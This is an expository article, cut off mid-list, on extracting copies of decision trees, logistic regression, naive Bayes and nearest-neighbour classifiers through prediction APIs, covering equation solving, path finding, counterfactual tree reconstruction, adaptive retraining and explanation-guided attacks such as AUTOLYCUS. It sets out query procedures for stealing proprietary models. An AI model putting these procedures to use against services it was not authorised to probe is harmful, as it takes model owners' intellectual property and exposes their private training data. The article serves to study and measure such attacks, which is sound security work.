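# Copying Interpretable Classifiers by Querying and Retraining: Decision Trees, Logistic Regression, Naive Bayes and k-Nearest Neighbours

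## Simple classifiers, explanations and what counts as a copy

In model extraction, someone who can use a machine-learning model but cannot inspect it makes a copy of it. The models covered here are classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. An attacker can copy a classifier by sending it inputs, recording its answers and training a second classifier on the recorded pairs. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) used this method and more direct ones to extract models from the commercial prediction services of Amazon and BigML. They had trained the target models in their own accounts as stand-ins for a victim's.

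Suppose a hypothetical lender takes applications through a web form. An applicant enters a yearly income of 28,000 and existing debts of 14,000, and the form returns "refused", an approval probability of 0.20, and a short list of reasons. The form uses a very small model that refuses anyone who earns under 30,000 and owes more than 10,000, and approves everyone else. The lender publishes neither this rule nor the loan records that produced it. But a competitor can build a training set of a thousand labelled examples by filling in the form for a thousand made-up applicants.

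The lender's classifier is the target model, and the competitor's copy is the surrogate. Extraction by retraining means fitting a new model to the target's outputs. For some simple models, the competitor can instead solve for the target's parameters directly. The next section covers this method.

Tramèr and colleagues give three motives for copying a model. A customer may want to avoid per-query charges (Google's minimum at the time was $0.50 per 1,000 queries). An attacker may want to infer something about the private training data, which is often easier with a copy. If the model is a spam or fraud filter, an attacker may want to practise evading it. These people need different things from a copy, so there is more than one measure of success.

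### The four model families

A decision tree is a branching series of tests, each usually on a single feature. An input follows the branches to an end point, or leaf, which holds a class and a confidence score. The lender's rule is a tree with two tests.

Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and turns the total into a probability with an S-shaped curve:

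$$P(\text{approve}\mid x)=\sigma(w\cdot x+\beta),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Logistic regression assigns an input to one class if the predicted probability of that class is above one half, and to the other class otherwise. The boundary between the classes is therefore a straight line when there are two features and a flat surface when there are more.

Naive Bayes scores each class by multiplying its share of the training data by how likely each of the input's feature values is within that class. It then picks the class with the highest score. It is called "naive" because it assumes that features are independent of one another within a class.

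A k-nearest-neighbours classifier stores its training examples. For a new input it finds the k closest ones, say five, and takes a majority vote.

Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara (2025), in *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, count trees, logistic regression and nearest neighbours among the models that are interpretable by design. They note that a tree gets harder to follow as it deepens. A linear model is also too much for anyone to take in when thousands of features matter. Still, a loan officer with the lender's tree on paper could work out any decision by hand.

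The applicant does not have the tree on paper. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) points out that people use "black box" both for a model too complicated for a human to understand and for a model that its owner keeps proprietary. The lender's tree is a black box only in the proprietary sense. Some researchers aim for models that are understandable but proprietary. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) proposes giving people completely faithful reasons for decisions about them while protecting the formula. The same paper acknowledges that an attacker could build a surrogate with enough queries even if the owner gave no reasons.

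### What LIME and SHAP return

Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". An owner who wants to keep the model private has to attach some other explanation to each prediction. The two dominant tools for this are LIME and SHAP. *AUTOLYCUS* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2023), which presents an extraction attack built around both tools, lists Microsoft, IBM, Amazon and Google among the providers whose platforms use them. Both tools can explain any classifier, because they only need to run it on chosen inputs.

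LIME approximates the target near one input with a much simpler model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define the explanation of an input $x$ as

$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\ \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

Here $f$ is the target and $G$ is a class of simple models, in practice linear ones. The weight $\pi_x$ shrinks with distance from $x$, $\mathcal{L}$ is the weighted error $g$ makes in approximating $f$, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity. In the LIME paper's example, a model predicts that a patient has flu. LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

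For tables of numbers the default procedure is more particular, and Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, set it out step by step:

1. LIME cuts the range of each numeric feature into bins, four by default.
2. It generates random inputs. For each feature it picks a bin at random and draws a value inside that bin.
3. It runs the target on these inputs and gives more weight to those that share more bins with $x$.
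4. It fits a weighted linear model with one yes-or-no variable per feature, "same bin as $x$" or not. The coefficients are the explanation.

The weight in step 3 is $\exp(-m/2\nu^2)$, where $m$ is the number of features whose bin differs from that of $x$. In LIME's documentation, the width $\nu$ is $0.75\sqrt{d}$ for $d$ features, and the number of random inputs is 5,000. With that width, an input that shares no bin with $x$ still gets a weight of about 0.41, compared with 1 for an input that shares every bin, so the weighting is only weakly local.

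By default, LIME divides each feature into bins at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of its background data, the sample of records that the owner supplies when setting the tool up. Suppose those percentiles for income are 32,000, 45,000 and 68,000. The applicant with an income of 28,000 gets an explanation that includes a line such as "income ≤ 32,000", with a negative weight for approval. That cut-off is a bin edge, whereas the tree's real test is at 30,000, and moving the test to 25,000 would not change the bin edge. If exactly a quarter of the lender's applicants owe more than 10,000, the top bin edge for debt matches the tree's other test, but only by coincidence.

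Garreau and von Luxburg also prove that, apart from sampling noise, an explanation depends only on which bins the input falls into. An applicant with an income of 31,000 therefore gets the same reasons as the one with 28,000 and the same debts, although the tree approves the first and refuses the second. How faithful the weights are depends on the target. For linear targets, *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) shows that a slightly simplified LIME returns coefficients proportional to the target's slopes, though a bad choice of $\nu$ can make an important feature vanish. For trees, their analysis of the default version finds artefacts that can mislead.

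SHAP answers a different question, namely how much each feature moved this prediction away from the average one. It borrows the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for dividing a joint payoff among players:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl(f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr)$$

$F$ is the set of all features, and $f(S)$ is the target's average output when only the features in $S$ take the applicant's values.

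The lender's tree is small enough to work this through. Suppose a fifth of applicants earn under 30,000 and, independently, a quarter owe more than 10,000. The tree refuses the 5 per cent who meet both conditions. If their approval probability is 0.20 and everyone else's is 1.00, the average is 0.96. Knowing only that this applicant earns under 30,000 lowers the average to 0.80, knowing only that they owe more than 10,000 lowers it to 0.84, and knowing both gives 0.20. Income therefore contributes −0.16 if it comes first and −0.64 if it comes second, an average of −0.40. Debt contributes −0.12 or −0.60, an average of −0.36. Adding both averages to 0.96 gives exactly 0.20.

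That exact sum is one of the properties Lundberg and Lee require of the method. For a linear model with independent features, they also give a shortcut, $\phi_i=w_i(x_i-E(x_i))$, which is the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average. In logistic regression, this shortcut applies to the weighted total before it goes through the S-shaped curve.

LIME and SHAP both yield an attribution ranking, an ordering of the features by their influence on one prediction, but only LIME adds bin edges. Oksuz and colleagues illustrate this with a decision tree that recommends crops from seven soil and weather measurements. For one input that the tree classified as "orange", LIME ranked humidity, potassium and phosphorus highest and gave an interval for each. The input's humidity was 91.71, and the nearby edge of the humidity interval was about 88.5. SHAP identified only potassium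 and humidity as influential and gave a number for each, but it did not indicate the value at which the prediction might change.

### What the attacker can send and see

The attacker chooses an input $x$ and always gets back the label $f(x)$. Many services also return confidence scores, one probability per class. In 2016 Tramèr and colleagues found that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML all returned these scores to high precision. Access to a service that returns no scores is called label-only.

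Explanations can reveal a confidence score that the service left out. If the owner applies SHAP to the class probability and returns both the average output and the contributions, anyone can add them up to recover the score.

Published attacks differ in what the attacker receives from the target. The attack by Oksuz and colleagues uses the label and the explanation. *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) re-examines that attack and adds an alternative that does not use explanations, but its attacker also receives the class probabilities. Both papers assume that the attacker knows the class names, the type and range of each feature (pH runs from 0 to 14, for instance), and the target's model family, such as decision tree or logistic regression. Oksuz and colleagues argue that an expert could work out the model family during retraining anyway.

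The attacker usually holds some auxiliary data, meaning inputs from the same domain as the target's training data. The attack uses a few of these inputs as seeds, from which it generates further queries. Both papers divide each dataset into 75 per cent for training the target, 15 per cent for testing and 10 per cent for the attacker. From the attacker's share they draw one seed per class when the service returns LIME explanations and five per class when it returns SHAP values. This setup somewhat favours the attacker, because the seeds come from the same dataset as the target's training data, whereas a real competitor might hold data on applicants from another country or decade. Oksuz and colleagues say an attacker with no data could start from default values but would need a larger query budget.

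The query budget is the largest number of inputs the attacker may send. Magara and colleagues allow 100 queries for a small breast-cancer dataset and 1,000 for each of five others. They count a prediction together with its explanation as one query, which matches how a customer would experience the service. However, with the default settings, LIME runs the target 5,000 times to produce one explanation, and none of those runs counts against the budget.

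### Accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence

Write $\hat f$ for the surrogate, $D$ for a test set of inputs $x$ with true labels $y$, and $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ for a function that equals 1 when the statement inside it holds and 0 otherwise. Accuracy is the share of test inputs on which the surrogate gives the true label:

$$\mathrm{Acc}(\hat f)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\mathbf{1}\bigl(\hat f(x)=y\bigr)$$

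Fidelity ignores the truth and compares the surrogate with the target:

$$\mathrm{Fid}_{\text{test}}(\hat f,f)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\mathbf{1}\bigl(\hat f(x)=f(x)\bigr)$$

Oksuz and colleagues call this quantity similarity, and Tramèr and colleagues write it as one minus the test error. The latter also measure agreement on a set $U$ of inputs drawn uniformly from the whole range of possible feature values:

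$$\mathrm{Fid}_{\text{unif}}(\hat f,f)=\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{x\in U}\mathbf{1}\bigl(\hat f(x)=f(x)\bigr)$$

They found 10,000 such inputs enough for stable estimates. Functional equivalence is the strictest standard, $\hat f(x)=f(x)$ for every possible input $x$.

Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) connect these measures to attackers' motives in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*. A thief who wants a free loan-scoring model cares about accuracy and has no use for the target's mistakes. Someone preparing to fool the target needs fidelity, which includes reproducing those mistakes, so the two aims conflict unless the target is perfect.

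A surrogate's accuracy and fidelity can differ by at most the target's error rate, because the two differ on an input only where the target is wrong. Suppose the target is right on 800 of 1,000 test inputs and the surrogate on 900. If the surrogate's 100 errors all fall where the target is right, then both are right on 700 inputs and they disagree on the other 300. The surrogate's accuracy is 90 per cent, ten points above the target's, but its fidelity is only 70 per cent. A surrogate that matched every true label would have a fidelity of 80 per cent.

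Tramèr and colleagues mention this possibility in a footnote, but it matters in the experiments. Oksuz and colleagues report target accuracies of around 0.8 on Adult Income, a census dataset, so the two measures could differ by about twenty points. On the crop data, all their targets except naive Bayes exceed 0.98, so for those targets the measures could differ by less than two points.

No finite test establishes functional equivalence. Magara and colleagues describe their attacker's goal as a "functionally equivalent" surrogate, but they measure fidelity, which is agreement on held-out data. Their breast-cancer test uses 85 held-out inputs, so one disagreement moves the score by 1.18 percentage points. Even agreement on all 85 would be compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with disagreement on about 3.5 per cent of such inputs. With ten thousand inputs and no disagreements, that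 figure falls to 0.03 per cent. The only way to be sure of equivalence is to compare the models themselves, for instance by checking every region in which a leaf of one decision tree overlaps a leaf of the other.

A surrogate can also have high fidelity without having learned anything about the original classifier. The lender's tree approves 95 per cent of applicants, so a surrogate that approves everybody has a fidelity of 95 per cent without making a single query. Suppose a real copy is tested on 1,000 applicants, of whom the tree refuses 50. The copy reproduces 45 of those refusals and wrongly refuses 55 of the other 950 applicants. Its fidelity is 94 per cent, a point lower than the constant guess, even though it reproduces 90 per cent of the refusals and the constant guess reproduces none. Averaging the agreement within each class ranks the copy higher, at about 92 per cent against 50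 for the constant guess.

Testing on uniformly drawn inputs does not reliably expose a copy that approves everybody either. If the form accepts debts up to 50,000 and incomes up to 1,000,000, the tree refuses only 2.4 per cent of uniform draws, so the copy scores 97.6 per cent. If income is capped at 100,000, the copy scores 76 per cent, though neither model has changed. A fidelity figure therefore needs a baseline for comparison. The obvious one is the share of inputs that receive the target's most common answer. Oksuz and colleagues provide another by training a surrogate on the attacker's own examples, without any queries.

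## What each model family contains and how it can be recovered exactly

A surrogate fitted to the target's answers is an approximation, and its maker can only estimate how often it disagrees with the target. Some targets can be recovered exactly. If a model's predictions depend on a short list of numbers, and each answer from the service gives an equation in those numbers, an attacker can collect enough answers to solve for them. Whether this works depends on what the model contains and what the service returns.

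### Logistic regression

A logistic regression on $d$ features contains $d$ weights and one constant. The S-shaped curve does little to hide them, because anyone can run it backwards. If the service returns the score $p$ for the input $x$, then

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=w\cdot x+\beta$$

The attacker can compute the left-hand side, the log-odds of $p$, and the right-hand side is linear in the $d+1$ unknowns. Each query therefore yields one linear equation, and the attacker needs exactly $d+1$ linearly independent equations to determine the whole model.

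Suppose a target has weights $w=(2,-1)$ and constant $\beta=0.5$. The attacker sends $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and gets back scores of 0.622, 0.924 and 0.378, whose log-odds are 0.498, 2.498 and −0.498. The first input sets both features to zero, so its log-odds are the constant. Subtracting it from the other two gives weights of 2.000 and −0.996. The small errors come from rounding the scores to three decimals.

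Tramèr and colleagues ran this attack on two-class models they had trained on public datasets. It took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies agreed with the targets on every input tested, and their probabilities differed by less than a billionth. The size of the training set does not affect the number of queries needed. The attacker can send all the queries in one batch because no query depends on an earlier answer.

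With $c$ classes, the model has a set of weights and a constant for each class, or $c(d+1)$ parameters. Tramèr and colleagues solved these larger systems numerically and got perfect copies with $c(d+1)$ queries, which came to 650 for a model of handwritten digits with ten classes and 64 features. The common softmax version, in which each class's probability is proportional to $e^{w_i\cdot x+\beta_i}$, can be copied with fewer. The logarithm of the ratio between two classes' probabilities is again linear in $x$, so $d+1$ sufficiently precise answers (65 for the digits) determine every prediction. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) gives one to four queries per parameter as typical for equation solving on linear models.

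An attacker can also do without confidence scores if the service returns counterfactual explanations. In *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) prove how many counterfactuals are needed to recover a linear classifier, including a logistic regression. They assume that the service returns the nearest input on the decision boundary, and the number needed depends on the distance measure it uses.

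With ordinary straight-line distance, one counterfactual is enough. The shortest path to a flat boundary meets it at a right angle, so the step from the input to its counterfactual is parallel to $w$. In the example, the nearest boundary point to $(1,0)$ is $(0,\,0.5)$. The step there, $(-1,\,0.5)$, is a multiple of $(2,-1)$, and the constant follows because the boundary passes through $(0,\,0.5)$. One more label query shows which class lies on each side. One counterfactual is also enough for any other distance that is differentiable away from zero.

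Suppose the service instead measures distance by adding up the absolute changes in the features. The nearest boundary point then differs from the query in only one feature, the one with the largest weight. From $(1,0)$ that point is $(-0.25,\,0)$. The attacker learns one point on the boundary and which feature weighs more, but not how much more. In this case, the procedure of Otto and colleagues needs $d+1$ counterfactuals, unless the first query happens to land on the boundary. Some services might return robust counterfactuals, which sit far enough past the boundary that small changes cannot undo the new decision. An attacker who knows the safety margin then needs $d+1$ labels as well as the $d+1$ counterfactuals. *DualCF* (2022) had already proved that, for a linear model, a counterfactual and its own counterfactual are enough to build a copy that fully agrees with the original.

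An input gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each feature, is just as revealing. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) note in *SoK*, their review of attacks that use explanations, that a single gradient identifies a linear model's weights.

Counterfactuals recover the boundary, and therefore every label, but not the confidence scores. Weights of $(4,-2)$ with a constant of 1 give the same line as $(2,-1)$ with 0.5, but make the probabilities change twice as steeply across it. A single score from any point off the line would determine the scale. The proofs also assume that features can take any real value and that the service finds the true nearest point. The first assumption fails for a loan form with yes-or-no fields, and the second fails for counterfactual tools that use heuristic search.

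### Naive Bayes

Naive Bayes multiplies a class's share by likelihoods that it looks up in stored tables, so the logarithm of the ratio between two classes' scores is a sum:

$$\ln\frac{P(1\mid x)}{P(0\mid x)}=\ln\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_0}+\sum_{j=1}^{d}\ln\frac{P(x_j\mid 1)}{P(x_j\mid 0)}$$

Here $\pi_1$ and $\pi_0$ are the class shares. Each feature adds its own term, whatever values the other features take.

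Suppose there are three categorical features with 2, 3 and 4 possible values, which makes 24 possible inputs. The attacker queries one input as a baseline and then changes one feature at a time, which takes 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 more queries. Comparing each answer with the baseline shows how much that change adds to the log-odds. Every other input combines two or three of these changes, so the attacker can calculate its log-odds by addition and recover all 24 predictions and their probabilities from seven confidence scores.

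If the baseline scores 0.5, its odds are 1 to 1. Suppose changing the first feature gives 0.75, or 3 to 1, and changing the third gives 0.9, or 9 to 1. Making both changes must then give 27 to 1, so the attacker can calculate the score of 0.964 without querying it. The number of queries saved grows quickly with the number of features. Ten features with four values each allow 1,048,576 inputs, and the attacker can calculate the scores for all of them from just 31.

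The attacker still does not learn the tables. The three-feature model stores 13 independent numbers (one class share and, for each class, 1 + 2 + 3 probabilities), but only seven combinations of them affect its answers. The attacker in effect recovers a logistic regression on six yes-or-no variables, which agrees with the target everywhere. The method requires every probability in the tables to be above zero, which the usual smoothing of the counts ensures.

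For numeric features, the Gaussian version of naive Bayes gives each class a bell curve with its own mean and variance. The log-ratio of two bell curves is a quadratic:

$$\ln\frac{P(x_j\mid 1)}{P(x_j\mid 0)}=a_jx_j^2+b_jx_j+c_j$$

The constants $c_j$ merge with the class-share term into a single number, which leaves $2d+1$ unknowns. A baseline query and two further values of each feature give the same number of equations. A model with 30 features stores 121 numbers (two means and two variances per feature, plus a class share), but 61 queries are enough to reproduce it. However, the terms can add up to extreme log-odds, and a score that the service reports as 1.000 gives no usable equation. The attacker may then have to look for inputs on which the two classes are closer in probability.

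### Decision trees: path finding

A decision tree's output stays constant until an input crosses a cut-off and then jumps, so an attacker cannot recover the tree by solving equations and has to find the cut-offs instead. Tramèr and colleagues devised path finding to do this, using the confidence score to identify the leaf that an input reaches. On BigML, the score depended on the training examples that had reached the leaf, so two leaves with the same label often had different scores.

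1. The attacker sends any input and notes the label and score of its leaf.
2. For each numeric feature, they hold the others fixed and try the lowest and highest allowed values. If the answers differ, they keep halving the interval until they have located each cut-off to a chosen precision.
3. For each categorical feature, they try every value.
4. The results give the conditions an input must meet to reach this leaf. Any different answer along the way belongs to another leaf, so the attacker takes an input from there and starts again. The search ends when no new leaves turn up.

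On the hypothetical lender's tree, the attacker might start with the applicant who earns 28,000, owes 14,000 and has an approval probability of 0.20. The probability changes to 1.00 when the attacker either raises the income to 30,000 or lowers the debt to 10,000. If the form accepts incomes up to 100,000, the attacker can find the income cut-off to the nearest unit by halving the search range about 17 times.

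The lender's two approving leaves both have a score of 1.00, so they share an identifier. This does no harm here, because the attacker gets two overlapping rules that give the right answers. But suppose another tree refuses only applicants with incomes between 40,000 and 41,000 and approves everyone else with the same score. An attacker who starts from an approved applicant tries the lowest and highest incomes, gets the same answer for both, concludes that income does not matter, and misses the refusals.

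BigML also accepted incomplete inputs. When the tree reached a test on a blank feature, it stopped and returned that internal node's prediction and score. A completely blank query therefore returned the prediction and score of the root, where the first test takes place. The attacker then filled in one feature at a time, and only the feature tested at the root changed the answer. After finding that feature's cut-off, the attacker could repeat the process one layer down.

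Tramèr and colleagues tried both versions on trees from BigML's public gallery. Four of them show how much the identifiers matter:

| Tree | Leaves | Distinct identifiers | Complete inputs only | Incomplete inputs allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax patterns | 318 | 318 | 101,057 queries, 100% fidelity | 29,609 queries, 100% fidelity |
| German credit | 26 | 25 | 1,722 queries, 100% fidelity | 1,150 queries, 100% fidelity |
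| Email spam | 219 | 78 | 42,324 queries, 87.20% fidelity | 21,808 queries, 99.70% fidelity |
| Steak survey | 193 | 28 | 3,652 queries, 92.45% fidelity | 4,013 queries, 100% fidelity |

The first attack on the steak tree used few queries because it visited only a fraction of the leaves. The fidelity figures are for test data. The spam copy scored 87.20 per cent on that data but 100 per cent on inputs drawn uniformly from the whole range, so uniform testing would have missed its faults.

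Theoretical results confirm that leaf identifiers can greatly reduce the number of queries an attacker needs. Black, Mazumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Query Complexity of Learning Axis-Aligned Partitions*, consider an attacker who wants the exact label of each of $n$ points. If a tree has a fixed number of leaves and each leaf has its own label, the attacker needs on the order of $d+\log n$ queries. If the leaves share only two labels, the number can be on the order of $n$. In the example of the narrow band of refused incomes, an attacker who sees distinct identifiers for the leaves on either side can find the band by repeated halving, using a few dozen queries even among a million possible incomes. An attacker who sees only labels has to keep guessing until a query lands inside the band.

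Some trees are easier to learn from labels. *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (Soltani Moakhar, Laoaron and colleagues, 2026) gives a label-only method in which the number of queries grows only with a power of the logarithm of the dataset's size. The method requires that the data form a regular grid and that no path through the tree test the same feature twice. The income band breaks the second condition, and without these conditions the number of queries can grow polynomially with the dataset's size.

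Path finding also copies real trees less accurately without leaf identifiers. In *TrEEStealer*, Sander, Rabich and colleagues (2026) reran it on ten trees trained with BigML's default settings, this time using only predictions. On the eight classification trees, its best fidelity ranged from 0.54, for a diabetes tree whose 126 leaves share two labels, to 0.95, for an iris tree with nine leaves and three classes. It copied one regression tree perfectly, with 28,088 queries, because a regression tree predicts a number, which can identify the leaf.

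### Decision trees: the Tree Reconstruction Attack

*From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) presents the Tree Reconstruction Attack, which needs neither identifiers nor halving because it uses a different kind of answer from the service. The attacker sends an input and a box, which is a permitted range for each feature. The service must return the nearest input inside that box with a different label, or report that there is none.

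The attacker starts with a box that covers every possible input and queries its centre. If the query returns a counterfactual, this reveals a cut-off, and the attacker splits the box there. If no counterfactual exists, the whole box has one label and is finished. The attacker repeats this until no unfinished boxes remain.

Suppose the lender's form accepts incomes up to 100,000 and debts up to 50,000. The lender approves the centre, an income of 50,000 and a debt of 25,000. The nearest refusal lies just below an income of 30,000, so the attacker splits there. The upper box contains no refusals, so it needs no further splits. The lender refuses the centre of the lower box, and the nearest approval inside that box lies at a debt of 10,000. A second split there leaves two boxes, each with a single label. The attacker has the exact tree after five queries.

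The attacker knows that the result is functionally equivalent to the target because the service has confirmed for each finished box that no exception exists. The attack also works on random forests, which combine the votes of many trees, because any forest is equivalent to a single larger tree. If the attacker runs out of queries early, the boxes found so far still make a usable classifier.

In the worst case, with $n$ distinct cut-offs spread evenly over $m$ features, the attack may need $2(1+n/m)^m-1$ queries, while someone who already knew the tree might need only $2n+1$ to verify it. For 20 cut-offs over four features, that is 2,591 queries compared with 41. Khouna and colleagues prove that no other method that keeps splitting the space in this way can guarantee a better ratio between the two.

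Their measured query counts are much lower. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting reoffending, the attack copied forests of 5 to 100 trees exactly with about 74 to 148 queries on average. The forests that took the most queries had 50 trees and some 9,151 nodes. But COMPAS has only five features, three of them yes-or-no, so even a huge forest has few distinct regions to find. On single trees, the attack usually needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than path finding. The difference was smaller for large trees on the two datasets with the most features.

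These counts are not directly comparable, because a path-finding query is an ordinary prediction request, while each query in the Tree Reconstruction Attack requires the service to solve an optimisation problem inside a box the attacker chooses. Khouna and colleagues used a specialised solver for this, and Magara and colleagues object that deployed explanation services rarely meet the requirement. An ordinary counterfactual service returns the nearest point with a different prediction, wherever it lies, so it might keep returning points on the same stretch of boundary and could never confirm that a box needs no further searching.

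### k-nearest neighbours

A k-nearest-neighbours classifier consists of its training examples, the value of $k$ and a way of measuring distance. It has no weights or cut-offs. With a thousand loan records and ten features, it contains ten thousand feature values and a thousand labels, and every new record adds to the total. A logistic regression on the same data has eleven parameters however many records there are.

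The confidence scores help little in solving for the records. If the score is the share of votes, with $k=5$ and two classes it can take only six values, and it stays constant until the set of five neighbours changes. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (2019) states that $n$ stored points can divide the space into as many as $\binom{n}{k}$ regions, each bounded by up to $k(n-k)$ flat surfaces. For a thousand points and $k=5$, the limits are about 8.25 trillion regions and 4,975 surfaces per region. Many of those regions will be empty, but the list to solve for is still long.

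The labels do not even determine which records the model contains. Suppose there is one feature and $k=1$, with refused applicants stored at 1 and 2 and approved ones at 4 and 7. The boundary lies at 3, halfway between 2 and 4, so deleting the records at 1 and 7 would change no prediction. Eppstein (2021), in *Finding Relevant Points for Nearest-Neighbor Classification*, shows that in any number of dimensions, points that do not help define the boundary can be deleted without changing a prediction. The attacker cannot be sure of the records at 2 and 4 either, because a pair at 1 and 5 would give the same boundary. An attacker could therefore have an exact copy of this classifier without knowing any of the records in it.

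That changes if the service returns the neighbour itself, for instance to illustrate a decision with the most similar past case. *Learning Nearest-Neighbor Maps from Adaptive Queries* (2026) points out that a learner can name the nearest stored point for every input only if it knows the entire stored set. Exact recovery here therefore requires recovering the training data.

Equation solving can still work on a model that stores training examples. Kernel logistic regression also keeps some of its examples, but its scores vary smoothly with an input's similarity to each of them. Tramèr and colleagues attacked such a model, which held 20 images of digits, by solving 50,000 equations in 1,490 unknowns, assuming the attacker knew how many images the model held. The solution exposed information about individual images.

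### The 2016 tests and the cost of labels alone

Tramèr and colleagues also ran these attacks on the live services. On Amazon, the digits model again took 650 queries, and a model of census data took 1,485. On BigML, the credit and steak trees took the same 1,150 and 4,013 queries as in the table. All four copies matched their targets on every input tested. The census model cost 15 cents to copy, and the slowest attack took about 35 minutes.

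For the census model, Amazon had replaced each numeric feature with bins split at percentiles of the training data, so the attackers had to find the bin edges before they could solve any equations. These edges were part of the model, unlike those in a LIME explanation. The results apply to the 2016 interfaces, which returned scores to many digits and accepted incomplete inputs.

If the service returns only labels, an attacker can still recover the boundary of a two-class logistic regression with a method from Lowd and Meek. In the earlier example, the target approves $(0,0)$ and refuses $(0,1)$. Repeatedly halving the gap between them leads to the boundary point $(0,\,0.5)$. A second search, along the first feature, leads to $(-0.25,\,0)$, and the line through the two points is the boundary. Ten queries narrow a search by a factor of about a thousand, whereas one precise score gives a complete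 equation. On the models that Tramèr and colleagues tested, this method took about 2,050 queries on average and 5,650 at most, about 50 times as many as equation solving.

An attacker who cannot choose the inputs can still deduce the labels of some other points with certainty. Otto and colleagues characterise every point whose label follows from a given set of answers. A linear classifier must refuse any point on the straight line between two refused applicants, and any point beyond a refused applicant on a straight line from an approved one. Checking whether a new point's label follows from the known answers requires solving one linear optimisation problem, which standard software does quickly.

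Lowd and Meek's method does not extend to logistic regressions with more than two classes. For those, Tramèr and colleagues instead used retraining from labels, which took about a hundred times as many queries as equation solving.

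## How a copy is built by querying and retraining

Extraction by retraining uses standard software to fit the surrogate to the target's answers and needs no equations. The published attacks therefore differ mainly in how the attacker picks the next input to send.

### Retraining from labels alone

Tramèr and colleagues compared three ways of spending a budget of $m$ queries when the service returns only labels.

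In uniform retraining, the attacker draws all $m$ inputs at random from the permitted ranges, queries them and fits a surrogate model to the answers. In line-search retraining, the attacker repeatedly halves the gap between inputs with different labels, as in Lowd and Meek's method. This concentrates the queries near the target's decision boundary, and the attacker trains the surrogate on all of them.

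Adaptive retraining divides the budget of $m$ queries into $r$ rounds. The attacker first queries the target on $m/r$ uniformly random inputs and trains a provisional surrogate. In each later round, they pick $m/r$ new inputs that the current surrogate is least certain about, send them to the target and retrain. For a logistic regression, these are inputs with a predicted probability close to one half.

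*Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) explains why choosing inputs helps. In active learning, the learner chooses which examples to ask about. Suppose the only feature is income, from 0 to 100,000, and the target approves everyone above some cut-off. A thousand random queries narrow the cut-off to a gap about 200 wide on average, while nine queries, each at the midpoint of the remaining range, narrow it to 195. In general, reducing the share of misjudged inputs to $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ random queries but only $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ chosen ones. For a linear classifier with $d$ features, the figures are roughly $d/\varepsilon$ and $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$, if the inputs follow a suitably regular distribution.

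Most active learners choose their queries from a pool of real examples. An attacker without such a pool must invent inputs, which theorists call query synthesis. Human annotators may find invented inputs awkward to label, but a prediction service labels them automatically. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* observes that any query-synthesis algorithm is therefore an extraction attack, with the same number of queries and the same guarantee.

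Tramèr and colleagues tested the three strategies on two-class logistic regressions, using from half to 100 times as many queries as the model had parameters. The two strategies that search for the boundary did better than uniform queries. Adaptive retraining did best, needing 827 queries on average to produce a copy that agreed with the target on over 99 per cent of tested inputs. With few queries, it also beat Lowd and Meek's method, which does better once the attacker has enough queries to search along every feature. Adaptive retraining worked about as well when the service converted each categorical feature into several yes-or-no variables. Lowd and Meek's method fails in that case because the attacker can no longer vary the model's inputs freely.

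With more than two classes, line search did no better than uniform queries, possibly because the attacker has to divide the searches among several boundaries. Adaptive retraining was still the best of the three. A hundred queries per parameter, or 26,000 queries on average and 65,000 for the digits model, brought agreement above 99.9 per cent. All three strategies made fewer errors on test data than on uniform inputs, so the real examples probably lay some way from the boundaries.

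Adaptive retraining refines the boundary the provisional surrogate already has, so it can fail if the first round of queries misses a region. For the tree that refuses only applicants with incomes between 40,000 and 41,000, a hundred uniform queries between 0 and 100,000 have a 63 per cent chance of hitting that band at least once. If they all miss it, the provisional surrogate approves everybody and has no boundary to refine.

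Tramèr and colleagues did not try label-only retraining on decision trees because they expected it to work badly. Tree-learning algorithms are greedy. They choose the best first test for the data, then the best next test within each branch, and do not revisit earlier choices. A slightly different set of queries can therefore produce a different first test and a different tree below it. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* cites an algorithm by Kushilevitz and Mansour that in theory avoids this problem for trees with yes-or-no features. It learns from labels alone, with a number of queries polynomial in the number of features, the number of nodes and $1/\varepsilon$. The resulting copy agrees with the target on all but a share $\varepsilon$ of uniformly drawn inputs, though it need not be a tree itself.

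### AUTOLYCUS

Oksuz and colleagues retrain trees anyway, along with the other three model families, in AUTOLYCUS, their attack built around LIME and SHAP. In their later review, Oksuz and colleagues set it apart from attacks that read a model's parameters off the explanation. AUTOLYCUS uses the explanation only to decide where to query next. It proceeds as follows:

1. The attacker draws a few seeds per class from their auxiliary data and puts them in a queue.
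2. They send the input at the front of the queue and store it with the label that comes back.
3. They read the explanation, rank the features by the size of their weights regardless of sign, and keep the top $k$.
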